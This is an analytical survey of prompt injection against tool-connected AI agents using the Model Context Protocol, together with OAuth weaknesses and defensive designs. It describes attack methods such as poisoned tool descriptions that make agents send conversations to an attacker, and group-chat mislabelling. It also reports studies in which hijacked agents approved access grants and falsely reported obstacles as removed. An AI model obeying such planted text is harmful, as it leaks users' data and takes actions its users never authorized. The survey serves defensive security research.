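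The group-chat attacks worked because of a mistake in the host. OpenClaw labelled messages from any member of the group as the user's own, but labelled tool results correctly. Developers train models to follow the user, so the mislabelling helped the attacker. Of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chats. Correcting the host might have stopped these 15, while a better model would probably have done little to stop them.

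The study also shows that the success rate depends heavily on the channel. The researchers used the same ten techniques and five goals in emails, a local to-do file and a public web tutorial. GLM-5 followed 50% of the instructions in the file, 6% of those in emails and none of those in the tutorial. The attack may have worked so well in the file because to-do files normally contain instructions.

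All five models ran in the same host, so the comparison between them is fair, but it doesn't isolate any effect of MCP. The attacks came from fixed templates, and a persistent attacker could probably do better. The paper gives no confidence intervals. On four of the models, attacks through links to code repositories succeeded in all four cases, but that is too few cases to estimate the success rate reliably.

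### Poisoned tool descriptions

An attacker who runs one of the connected servers succeeds much more often in *Log-To-Leak* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2026). The attacker's server offers a logging tool, and a description on that server contains an instruction for the agent to call it after finishing the user's task. The call sends the attacker the user's question, the name of the last server used, that server's response and the agent's answer. The attacker can write descriptions only for their own server and can't see the conversation until the agent sends it.

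The researchers used 555 requests across servers for GitHub, Mapbox, PayPal, Yahoo Finance data and the browser tool Playwright. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and server, the attack succeeded in 63% to 100% of runs. In the other two, GPT-5 never produced a valid tool call, so the attack's 0% success rate doesn't measure the model's resistance.

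In 16 of the 18 working combinations, the injection changed the completion rate for the user's task by less than 7 percentage points. In the other two, GPT-5 with GitHub and GPT-5 with Mapbox, the rate fell by 21.5 and 18.4 points. A user who judged the agent by its answers would therefore rarely have had reason to suspect an attack.

As a baseline, the researchers used a simpler instruction to call the same tool, keeping the model, server and requests the same to isolate the effect of the wording. On GPT-4o with GitHub, the simpler instruction succeeded in 38% of runs and the full version in 63%. Two attacks from earlier research succeeded in only about 4%. The comparison with those attacks is less fair because the researchers had to adapt them to MCP, but it shows how widely the success rate for one model can vary with the attack.

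These high rates may not hold for other poisoned descriptions. Calling a logging tool looks routine, and a model might be more suspicious of an instruction to send money. The attack also required the host to allow the call without separate approval. It worked in Cursor with GPT-5.1 and in Claude Desktop with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the researchers didn't measure how often.

Other benchmarks cover a wider range of poisoned tools. Hu and colleagues describe MCPTox, which uses real MCP servers, and MCP-SafetyBench, which includes twenty types of attack on servers, hosts and users.

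### What the developers report

The newest models do much better in their developers' tests. Many of these results come from Gray Swan, a security company that collects attacks through a competition called the IPI Arena. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. Attacks on Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from any other company, succeeded 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts.

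OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This test and the one that gave Opus 5's 2.0% probably used different sets of attacks, so the two models' rates aren't directly comparable. OpenAI's set had 1,810 attacks from the first two quarters of 2026 and was apparently harder to resist, at least for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rate in the Opus 5 comparison was 20.0%.

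In OpenAI's own test, the share of indirect injections that succeeded against the model fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. However, OpenAI used the same approach, an automated attacker called GPT-Red, in both the training and the test. In the card, OpenAI reports using attackers kept out of training for both jailbreak evaluations, but it doesn't mention doing so for prompt injection. The Gray Swan result is better evidence because an outside company supplied the attacks.

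Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, seems at least as resistant as Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports similar or better results on every injection test, but warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a gain for Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model.

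Safeguards outside the model can lower the rate further, though their effect varies greatly.

| Model and test | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser, per attack | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use, within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, browser, per attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | Not reported | 8.5% |

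The first row comes from Anthropic, which also tested an older set of safeguards that lowered the rate only to 7.6%. The Opus 4.6 and 4.8 figures come from VentureBeat's reports on Anthropic's system cards. The newer Opus 4.8 looks worse than Opus 4.5 without safeguards. The later test probably used a stronger attacker, given that the rate within that test fell from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8.

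Injections can also succeed at very different rates against the same model in different settings. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. A low success rate in coding is therefore weak evidence that an agent connected to a browser will resist injections.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% success rate for attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The result is excellent, but the headline overstates it. If attacks succeeded in 2% of all such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no successes about 7% of the time. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.8 had also reached a 0% attack success rate in 129 browser environments with safeguards on and extended thinking off. The Decoder also notes OpenAI's December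 2025 admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

The academic tests described here cover older models than these system cards do, so there is little independent evidence about the newest ones. Gray Swan is a separate company, but it works with the developers, who choose what to publish.

### Training, warnings and classifiers

Developers train models to resist injection by attacking them. In OpenAI's version, an automated attacker plants instructions in content that the model reads during a task. Training reinforces responses in which the model ignores the planted instructions and still finishes the legitimate work. If it didn't also require finishing the work, the model could learn to distrust everything it reads.

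Training a model to resist injections probably works best on attacks that resemble those in training. Training it against a user's attempts to override the developer isn't enough to protect it from instructions in tool results and other outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when attacks came directly through chat, but higher rates when they came through tools and outside content.

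A host's developer can also add warnings to the prompt without changing the model. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tested several defences of this kind on agents that manage computer networks. Without a defence, the agents took an unsafe action in 82.5% of attack cases. A safety instruction reduced this to 25.6%, and spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, reduced it to 18.3%. Using a language model to remove suspicious content in a second pass reduced it to 10.0%. With this last defence, the agents took a useful action in 84.6% of cases, compared with 16.7% without a defence, because an agent that obeys the attacker usually doesn't do what the user asked.

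Warnings did much less against the poisoned logging tool. Hu and colleagues tried prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the outside text. The attack's success rate on GPT-4o with GitHub fell only from 62.6% to 59.6%. Repeating the request may not help much when the attacker wants the agent to complete that request and then make one extra call.

An input classifier is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that scans outside text for instructions before the agent's main model reads it. If it finds any, the host can remove the text, add a warning for the main model or stop the task. The classifier doesn't have to carry out the user's task, so its developer can train it only for detection. But injected instructions are hard for both the classifier and the main model to recognize, because harmless text often contains instructions too.

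In Hu and colleagues' tests, a classifier called DataSentinel marked all 100 poisoned tool descriptions as safe. Another classifier caught 91 of the 100 but also flagged 85.5% of the harmless descriptions, which makes it almost useless. Tool descriptions are particularly hard to classify because even harmless ones are meant to instruct the model.

Even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose, to use invented numbers, one document in 10,000 contains an injection, and a classifier catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. It would raise about 100 false alarms for each real attack. If it asked the user about each flagged document, the user would soon learn to dismiss the warnings without reading them.

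Attacks adapted to a particular defence have generally succeeded far more often than the fixed attacks its developers used to test it. A low success rate is therefore more convincing when the attacker in the test could see the defence and had time to work around it. In its browser tests, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment, and it warned that even a 1% success rate is a meaningful risk.

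### From one attempt to a hundred

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The chance is about 10% with ten attempts and more than 99% with 500.

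Real attempts are not independent. Suppose an agent always obeys a certain instruction in 1% of situations and never obeys it in the other 99%. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts in one randomly chosen situation also has only a 1% chance of succeeding at all. Repeating a failed attack adds little to the chance of success if the model tends to respond to the same text in the same way.

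Published results lie between these extremes. The table compares the measured rates with those the formula gives.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
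| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The measured 63% happens to match the worked example, although the success rate for one attempt was almost five times as high as in the example. The formula overestimates the risk in every row, most obviously for long series of attempts. This is probably because a few easily attacked scenarios account for most of the early successes, while every attempt fails in many of the others.

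The formula can also underestimate the risk, because a real attacker may learn from failures. In *IterInject*, revised attacks succeeded in hundreds of cases where the first version had failed. But a company that notices the first failed attempt can block the sender.

Outcomes at different companies aren't independent either. If an attacker sends one email to 100 companies that use the same model and host, the result is likely to be the same at many of them. The average number of successes may still be one, but that average could come from a small chance of dozens of successes at once. An operator still learns more from a rate measured over 15 attempts than from a rate for one, because a stranger who can send one email can usually send 15.

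### Does success rise with the number of connected tools?

No experiment found so far varies only the number of tools. More tools might make a model easier to confuse, or the extra text might reduce the planted instruction's influence.

The closest result comes from *Breaking the Protocol*, where the attack success rate rose from 47.8% with one server to 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. One server was always hostile, so each added server was an honest one that the attacker could target. The attack spread to other servers in 34.2% of cases with two servers and 72.4% with five.

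A simple calculation reproduces these figures without any change in how easily the model is fooled. Suppose that the attack fails 52.2% of the time with one server, and that each additional server gives the attacker one more independent 20% chance. The success rate with *n* servers would then be:

1 − 0.522 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹

This gives 58.2%, 66.6% and 78.6% for two, three and five servers, all within half a percentage point of the measured rates. The results can therefore be explained without assuming that the model becomes more likely to obey a given injected instruction as servers are added, though the match doesn't prove this explanation.

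*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) varied which tool result contained the injection. With GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, the attack succeeded in 12 of 20 trials when the injection was in the first tool result, 4 of 20 when it was in the second, and 2 of 20 when it was in the third. It never succeeded from the fourth or fifth, but the paper treats only the first three as part of the agent's normal sequence, so the agent may often have finished before reaching the later ones. If the pattern holds for other models, an extra tool call before the agent reads the injection might even lower the success rate. But an agent can have fifty tools and call only one, so this result doesn't show how the number of available tools affects the success rate either. Pynt's 92% doesn't show this because it estimates how often the conditions for an attack occur together.

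A better experiment would keep the model, the user's task, the planted instruction, the tool that returns it and the tool the attacker wants to use the same. Researchers would then add ten, fifty or a hundred harmless tools that neither the user nor the attacker needs, and measure attack success and task completion. They would also have to repeat the test with tool descriptions that load only on demand.

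Even if the success rate stayed flat, a new connection could still supply the tool that an attack had lacked.

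## What do access tokens and permissions limit?

An agent that obeys a planted instruction can do only what its credentials allow. For a remote MCP server, the usual credential is an access token, a string that the client sends with every request to show that a user has granted it access. The token's scope, the set of operations and resources it permits, can block much of what an attacker wants to do. But a token can't show whether the user asked for a particular call, and a hijacked agent sends the same valid token as before the attack.

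### How a client gets a token

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, part of the July 2026 specification, sets out an authorization procedure that builds on OAuth. When a user first connects an assistant to a remote calendar server, for example, the client sends a request without a token, and the server refuses it. The refusal includes the address of a short document about the server and, ideally, the scope the client should ask for, such as `events:read`. The document names the authorization server, which checks who the user is and issues tokens. The company that runs the calendar server may also run the authorization server, but it doesn't have to.

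The client also needs an ID so that the authorization server can tell the user which application is requesting access. In the preferred method, the ID is a web address where the developer publishes the application's name and its return addresses, where the authorization server may send the user's browser afterwards. An older method, dynamic client registration, lets any program register itself immediately.

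The client then opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. The user signs in, sees what access the application is requesting, and approves it. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code, which the client exchanges for the token. A precaution called PKCE protects against a thief who intercepts the code. The client generates a secret beforehand, sends only a value derived from it at the start, and reveals the secret in the exchange.

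In both steps, the client must specify which MCP server the token is for. The client then sends the token with every request to the calendar server, which must check each time that the token is valid, hasn't expired and was issued for that server.

Local servers that communicate over stdio take their credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts, instead of using this procedure. Often the credential is a pasted API key, which grants whatever access its creator allowed, possibly years ago and for another purpose.

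Remote servers often implement OAuth incorrectly. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. Two of the flaws could allow attacks that need neither a model nor a planted instruction. On 114 servers, anyone could register a client with any return address. An attacker could then send a user a link to the genuine consent page, and if the user approved, the attacker would receive the authorization code. On 81 servers, a client could omit PKCE or use a weak form of it, so a stolen code might be enough to get a token.

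The 119 servers aren't typical of all servers with OAuth. The researchers began with 2,428 and kept only those that offered dynamic registration and that they could test from start to finish, so the 96.6% with a registration flaw describes only servers with that riskier feature. Some of the flaws are also minor on their own, such as a consent page that doesn't show the return address. Still, sampling is unlikely to fully explain a failure rate of 100%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers couldn't keep up with the changing rules. MCP had no mandatory authentication in November 2024, adopted OAuth in March 2025 and added the check on a token's intended server that June.

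### Why a token should work at only one server

Suppose the user also connects a malicious server, like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration that offered a fact of the day. Like any server, it receives a token with every request. If the calendar server accepted that token, the malicious server's operator could use it to read the user's appointments without fooling the model. The specification therefore requires each server to reject tokens that the authorization server issued for other servers.

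MCP also forbids token passthrough, in which a server forwards a client's token to another service. This would be the easiest way for the calendar server to call another company's calendar service when answering a request. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that if the client's token works at the service behind the server, a client can call that service directly and avoid the server's request limits, validation and monitoring. The service may also log the server's calls under the wrong program, which makes an incident harder to investigate. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use it at the others.

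The calendar server should instead obtain its own token for the service behind it, using a separate authorization. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers, and 81 of them linked to an outside service this way. A single request from the agent may therefore depend on two tokens with different permissions, and the user may remember approving only one.

### The confused deputy attack on proxy servers

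Some MCP servers, which the guide calls proxy servers, connect many clients to another company's service. A proxy server often uses a single client ID at that service for all of its clients' requests. This allows a confused deputy attack in which the deputy is the proxy server instead of the model.

The user first connects a legitimate assistant through the proxy and approves the proxy's access at the outside service. The service sets a cookie in the user's browser to remember the approval. The attacker then registers a client with the proxy, gives a return address they control and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the service receives the cookie and the same proxy ID the user approved earlier, so it skips the consent screen. The service sends a code to the proxy, which issues its own code and sends that to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the proxy's code for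 a token and can use the outside service as the user, even though the user never approved the attacker's client.

To prevent this, the proxy must ask the user to approve each client separately before sending them to the outside service. The consent page must name the client, list the permissions it requests and show the return address. The proxy then records which clients each user has approved. In the attack, the user would see a request from an unfamiliar application and could refuse it.

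This protection works well as long as the user reads the page. But it only blocks clients the user hasn't approved, so it doesn't stop a hijacked agent, which acts through an approved client.

### Who is calling, and what the user wanted

When all the checks succeed, a server has good evidence that an approved client sent the request for a known user and that the token permits the call. An attack can meet all of these conditions. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of authorization between agents, describes this situation: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

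The server receives only the tool call, so it can't check the intended use. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), which proposes a different way of asking for consent, notes that MCP leaves the host to work out what the user wants. The host is better placed to do this, but it has to rely on a model's proposal, which the attacker may have shaped.

*AIP* (2026) points out that an OAuth token doesn't record a chain of delegation, such as when one agent hands a task to another, which then calls a tool. Its proposed protocol would add this record and let each agent pass on less authority than it holds. These changes could limit the damage and would help anyone investigating an incident. But better records of identity don't solve the problem, because if planted text hijacked the first agent, every signature in the chain would still be genuine.

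Even an approval on a consent screen may not come from the user. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested browser agents that used Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. In one scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A note on the page claimed that an access review was holding up the work and told the reader to choose the default positive option. The agent followed a link, pressed "Approve access" for an outside application and reported that it had removed the obstacle. In another scenario, the agent registered an address where the service would send future billing events. The unauthorized action went through in all 73 attack runs that had no defense in place.

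Hossen added an instruction to the prompt saying that only the user's task could authorize a grant. With Claude Haiku 4.5, 7 of 10 consent attacks still succeeded. He then moved the check to the service. Before each run, the service received a list of what the user's task authorized, and it rejected everything else. The agents still sent the attacker's request in all 70 runs with this check, and the service rejected it every time. It also allowed the action in all 73 control runs where the user had asked for it.

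The tests used simulated services that didn't require a password at the approval step, so a real service might be harder to attack. Somebody also has to write the list, which is a bigger difficulty. The billing-events task was to "complete any pending setup tasks" in a guide, and the guide supplied the address. Hossen counts this as unauthorized because the user never chose the address. That seems right for an attack, but a user who gives such a vague instruction presumably wants the agent to follow a legitimate guide, and the service would reject the address in that guide too. MCP's authorization procedure sends the server's address and a scope to the authorization server but doesn't describe the user's task, so a company that wanted this check would have to build it.

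### One repository or all of them

Permissions can make most unwanted calls impossible, although they apply to wanted and unwanted calls alike. In the Pacman attack, the agent had access to everything in the user's GitHub account. The table compares that access with a token that can only read the one public repository.

| Action the attacker wants | Token for all repositories, read and write | Read-only token for the public repository |
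|---|---|---|
| Read the issues on the game | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read a private repository | Allowed | Refused |
| Publish a pull request | Allowed | Refused |
| Change or delete code | Allowed | Refused |
| Send data through a connected mailbox | Depends on the mail connection | Depends on the mail connection |
| Give the user a false summary | Needs no token | Needs no token |

The narrow token would have prevented the theft while still letting the user ask about the open issues. But the stranger's text would still have reached the model, and the agent's other connections would have remained available. The earlier agent with a customer database, web fetching, mail and a code repository had at most 27 paths for stealing data and 9 for harmful changes. With the narrow token, the repository supplies outside text but no private data or outward action, which leaves 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 paths for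 stealing data and 3 × 2 = 6 for harmful changes. An attacker could still plant an issue that leads the agent to search the mailbox and email the results.

The narrow token also makes the agent less useful, because the agent can't fix the bugs it reads about. A developer who wants fixes could let the agent write to that one repository. The agent could then publish a pull request, but it couldn't get any private data from GitHub to include. The remaining danger would be malicious changes to the game's code.

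In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) measured how a narrower scope affects attacks that have already fooled the model. The study used 128 invented tasks involving files, calendars, mail and payments, and five small models that run on a single computer. After each model had read the planted text, the software recorded its next request and submitted that request to the service with different credentials. Reusing the same request kept chance out of the comparison, since a model might otherwise obey the attacker in one run and not in the next.

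In 6,374 valid decisions, the models chose an action outside the user's task 2,054 times. With a broad token, 1,649 of these actions succeeded, and the other 405 failed for reasons unrelated to permissions. With a token limited to the actions and resources the task needed, none succeeded. The limited token prevented the service from carrying out the attacker's actions, but the models were just as compromised.

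Hagverdiyev acknowledges that a result of zero isn't surprising, because the service was built to refuse anything outside the scope. The narrow tokens also blocked none of the 2,463 permitted requests, but the researcher had written the right scope for every task in advance. Real users rarely know exactly what a task will need before it starts. The study is therefore good evidence that a correct scope contains this kind of attack, but it didn't measure how often people choose a correct one.

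Two of the test conditions combined the narrow scope with further protection. In one, the client had to prove that it held a secret key, so a thief couldn't use a stolen token. In the other, a separate program made the decision. Neither could improve the result, because the narrow scope alone had already brought it to zero. The secret key probably wouldn't help against injection anyway, because a hijacked agent sends its requests through the client that holds the key.

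Scope offers little protection when the attacker wants something the task already allows. In an early trial of the same study, an agent made a legitimate payment twice, and the scope permitted both. Permission to send mail usually doesn't limit the recipients, so an agent allowed to answer customers may also be able to write to an attacker. A service could restrict recipients, amounts or the number of payments, but it would need more detailed rules than a list of operations and resources.

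### How a narrow token becomes a broad one

MCP's rules can lead a client to request more access than it needs. If the server's first refusal doesn't name a scope, the client should request every scope in the server's published list. The rationale is that a general-purpose client lacks the information about the service to choose, so the authorization server and the user should decide on the consent screen. A user who wants to get started will probably accept the whole list, especially if the scopes have names like `db:*`.

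The guide recommends that server developers start with a few low-risk permissions and ask for more when the client first needs them. When a call requires a permission that the token lacks, the server refuses the call and names the missing permission. A client that acts for a user should then request a new token with both the old permissions and the new ones. The token therefore tends to gain permissions over time, and this procedure doesn't remove them when the task is finished.

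Requesting permissions only when they are needed is much better than granting them all at the start, but an injection can also trigger a request. If planted text leads an agent with read-only access to try to change a file, the server will refuse, and the client may then show the user a consent screen for write access. The user is in the middle of a task and may assume the assistant needs it. If the agent also controls the user's browser, Hossen's results suggest that the agent might approve the request itself. A company can avoid this by configuring its authorization server never to issue certain permissions to agents.

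### What changed in July 2026

The July 2026 version of MCP tightened credential handling. A client may deal with dozens of authorization servers, and an attacker who runs one could try to get the client to send it a code that an honest server had issued. PKCE doesn't prevent this mix-up attack, because the client would send the attacker its secret along with the code. The client must now record which authorization server it intends to use before it opens the browser. If the reply names its issuer, the client must compare that name with its record and stop if they differ.

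Authorization servers should include their name in their replies, but Model Context Protocol doesn't yet require it. If a server neither includes its name nor advertises that it will, the client continues without the check. A later version of the protocol is expected to make the name compulsory.

Model Context Protocol also clarifies how a client must handle the credentials that identify it, which are separate from the token a user grants it. The client must store these credentials under the name of the authorization server that issued them and never present them to another. If an MCP server switches to a new authorization server, the client has to register again. The same version deprecated dynamic client registration, the source of the most common flaw in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. Servers may still offer it for compatibility, so the flaw won't disappear soon.

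These changes don't affect a hijacked agent, because it has a genuine token from the right issuer. Removing protocol sessions does affect it, because the handles that replaced them pass through the model's context.

### Can planted text steal a usable handle?

Kale (2026) claims in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that anyone who can insert or read a handle, such as a shopping cart ID, can exploit it. For example, an injection in a support ticket could lead the agent to reveal a handle to an attacker.

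The draft edition of Model Context Protocol's security guide requires servers that use authorization to verify every request and forbids them to treat possession of a handle as authentication. It also recommends tying each handle to a user, for instance by storing the cart under both the handle and the user ID from the verified token. Whether the attack works depends on which of these checks the server's developer has implemented.

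| Attempt | Server checks only the handle | Server checks the token but not the handle's owner | Server checks the token and the handle's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker submits the victim's handle | Succeeds | Succeeds if the attacker has an account | Fails |
| Victim's agent submits the attacker's handle | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Victim's agent misuses the victim's own handle | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

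A server that uses authorization but checks only the handle breaks the rule. Without authorization, the server has no user to compare the handle with, so anyone who has the handle can use it. The middle column, where the server verifies the token but not the handle's owner, is more worrying. Tying handles to users is only a recommendation, so a developer could forget the owner check and still believe that the server complied. An attacker with an ordinary account could then use a stolen handle to open another customer's cart, or plant their own handle so that the victim's agent puts private data where the attacker can read it.

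Kale is therefore right about carelessly built servers, but the paper's title presents a mistake that developers can make as a requirement of the specification. Kale's remedy, validating the handle on every request, is close to what the specification already recommends. Neither would help in the case in the table's last row, where the correct user's agent submits that user's own handle for the wrong purpose.

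### Enterprise-managed authorization

With ordinary consent screens, employees decide whether to approve each server, though they may know little about it. Enterprise-managed authorization, an optional extension of MCP, moves that decision to the company's identity provider, the system employees use to sign in to their work accounts. An administrator decides which employees may use which servers through which applications. The identity provider then confirms each employee's access, so employees don't have to approve each server separately. Jaiswal lists the extension's stable version among the MCP project's mid-2026 releases.

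With central management, an administrator can refuse unknown servers, set narrow permissions for everybody and cut off access when someone leaves. The administrator can also use the central list to find agents that can read both outside mail and payroll records, if anyone checks for such combinations.

But the consent screen was also a small obstacle to adding connections, and the extension removes it. When an administrator enables a mail server for 500 employees, as many as 500 agents at once gain a new source of outside text and a new way to send data out. Some of those agents may already have had everything else an attack needs. Whether companies are safer depends on whether administrators use the control to limit connections or mainly to spare employees the prompts. A hijacked agent is no easier to detect with these tokens than with any others.

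### Servers without any authorization

All of this assumes that the server requires a token, but authorization is optional in MCP. *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026), by Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems, gives an idea of how many servers do without it. Censys found 12,520 reachable MCP services at 8,758 addresses as of 28 April 2026. Its scanner requested each service's list of tools, resources and prompts, which a server with a proper OAuth setup would have rejected. Judging by their tool names, 687 of the services offered control over a computer. About 90 had a tool called `run_command` or something similar.

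Censys never called any of the tools, so the count doesn't show that they work. A tool might need a separate password or lead to an empty test system. Some of the servers are probably decoys, including one that offered what looked like a company's API keys. Another was named "Complete-Malicious-MCP-Server", and its tool descriptions closely resemble the published demonstrations of tool poisoning. The total is also an unreliable measure of growth. It had passed 21,000 by 6 May, but Censys had begun scanning only on 24 April, so much of the increase probably came from wider coverage.

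Because the scan looked for open servers, it can't show what share of all servers are open. Zhou and colleagues give a rough estimate based on 7,973 live remote servers they found through two search engines for internet-connected systems. Of these, 3,233 (41%) required no credentials, 29% used a fixed key or token, and 30% used OAuth. In a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations. But one was meant for a company's internal use, and through it anyone could access more than 5,000 records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

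An attacker can call an open server's tools directly, without prompt injection. Requiring a token would stop this, although Censys cites the GitHub attack as proof that it wouldn't stop injection. A token requirement could still block one way of planting instructions. Censys classified 642 of the services as memory stores, where agents keep notes for later tasks. A stranger who can write to such a store can leave instructions there, and the owner's agent may later read them as its own notes.

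## Can an agent be designed so that outside text cannot direct its tools?

A narrow token limits what a hijacked agent can do at one service, but the model can still choose any call the token permits. A developer can go further by keeping outside text away from the part of the agent that chooses tools, or by having ordinary code check where each value in a call came from. Such code doesn't need to recognise an attack, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording it. Trained models and classifiers, by contrast, do badly against persistent attackers. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, describes a paper in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

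### The Rule of Two

The simplest design rule limits what an agent can do in one session. According to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of these properties until somebody can reliably detect prompt injection:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

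If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to approve the agent's actions. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but also covers harmful changes, such as deleted files.

An agent connected to a mailbox and a web-fetching server has all three properties. Its developer can remove any one of them.

| Property removed | What the agent can still do | What the user gives up |
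|---|---|---|
| A | Read and send mail | Mail from unknown senders, and the open web |
| B | Browse and fill in forms, without the user's logins | The mailbox |
| C | Read all mail and search the web | Sending mail to new recipients without approval, and opening addresses the agent has composed |

A developer can easily get the last row wrong by restricting only outgoing mail, because the agent can still put stolen text in a web address. In Meta's example of a travel assistant, the agent can open only addresses that a trusted source returned.

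An agent can also change configuration during a session. It might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to send anything out before it opens internal systems. Any planted instructions would still be in its context, but they could not make it send internal data out.

Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe". Willison objected that an agent with A and C can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without B can change only unimportant things, such as those in a sandbox. Meta then changed "safe" to "lower risk".

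The rule still holds under this reply, but whether an agent has B becomes a matter of judgement. The agents that paid fake licence fees to malicious websites needed no private data, and a developer could easily have missed that a payment tool counts as a sensitive system. An agent with A and B can also give its user false information, which Meta lists among the less serious outcomes that the rule doesn't prevent.

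### Separating reading from acting

Much useful work needs all three properties, so other designs divide the agent instead. In 2023, Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) summarises it as a privileged model that has the tools but never receives untrusted data, and a quarantined model that processes that data without any tools.

If the Supabase demonstration had used a quarantined model to read the attacker's support ticket, that model might have followed the instruction in it but couldn't have queried the database, and the model with database access would never have received the instruction.

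The quarantined model still has to pass on some information, and the safest way is through a form with fixed choices, set before the model reads the ticket. Suppose the form allows one of four severity levels and one of ten product components, and ordinary code rejects any other answer. An attacker who completely controls the quarantined model can then choose among 40 results, none of which contains an instruction. The attacker can still choose a false result, so if the agent wakes an engineer for every critical ticket, they can wake one by rating a minor ticket critical.

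A summary doesn't fit on such a form, so the host can instead store the text in a variable and give the privileged model only the variable's name. The model can pass the name to a tool, such as one that sends mail, and the host inserts the text when it calls the tool.

*Language-Based Agent Control* also presents ELBA, a system that lets a model keep some tools after reading outside text but reduces the model's privileges to those of the text's source. After reading a stranger's bug report, an agent could do only what the stranger could, such as comment on a public issue. This directly addresses the confused deputy problem, because the agent loses any authority the attacker lacked.

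### Fixing the plan first

If the privileged model doesn't need to read outside text, it can write the whole plan at the start. CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) has a model write the plan as code. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues explain that this plan can't depend on what the tools return.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send the Q3 figures to the address in the notes for tomorrow's meeting. The plan is to read the calendar entry, extract the address, fetch the figures and send them. Someone who can edit the notes can't add a step that searches the mailbox or deletes a file, but they can replace the address with their own. The agent will then send them the figures, using only the tools the user wanted it to use.

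A fixed plan also rules out some tasks. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contain. If *S*(*d*) is the set of call sequences that solve the task when the data are *d*, the condition is:

⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible *d*

Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague meets this condition, but completing today's tasks from a to-do app doesn't, because the agent must read the list to know which tools it needs. An attacker's instructions also look most natural in requests like the to-do example.

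### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control deals with the arguments as well as the choice of tools. Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built an agent called FIDES around it. Every piece of data carries a label with two parts: its origin, which is trusted or untrusted, and the set of people permitted to read it. When the agent derives new data from two labelled items, the result is untrusted if either item was, and only people who could read both items may read it:

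(*o*₁, *R*₁) combined with (*o*₂, *R*₂) = (untrusted if *o*₁ or *o*₂ is untrusted, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

Nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a model's output, so the basic method gives the output the combined label of the whole context.

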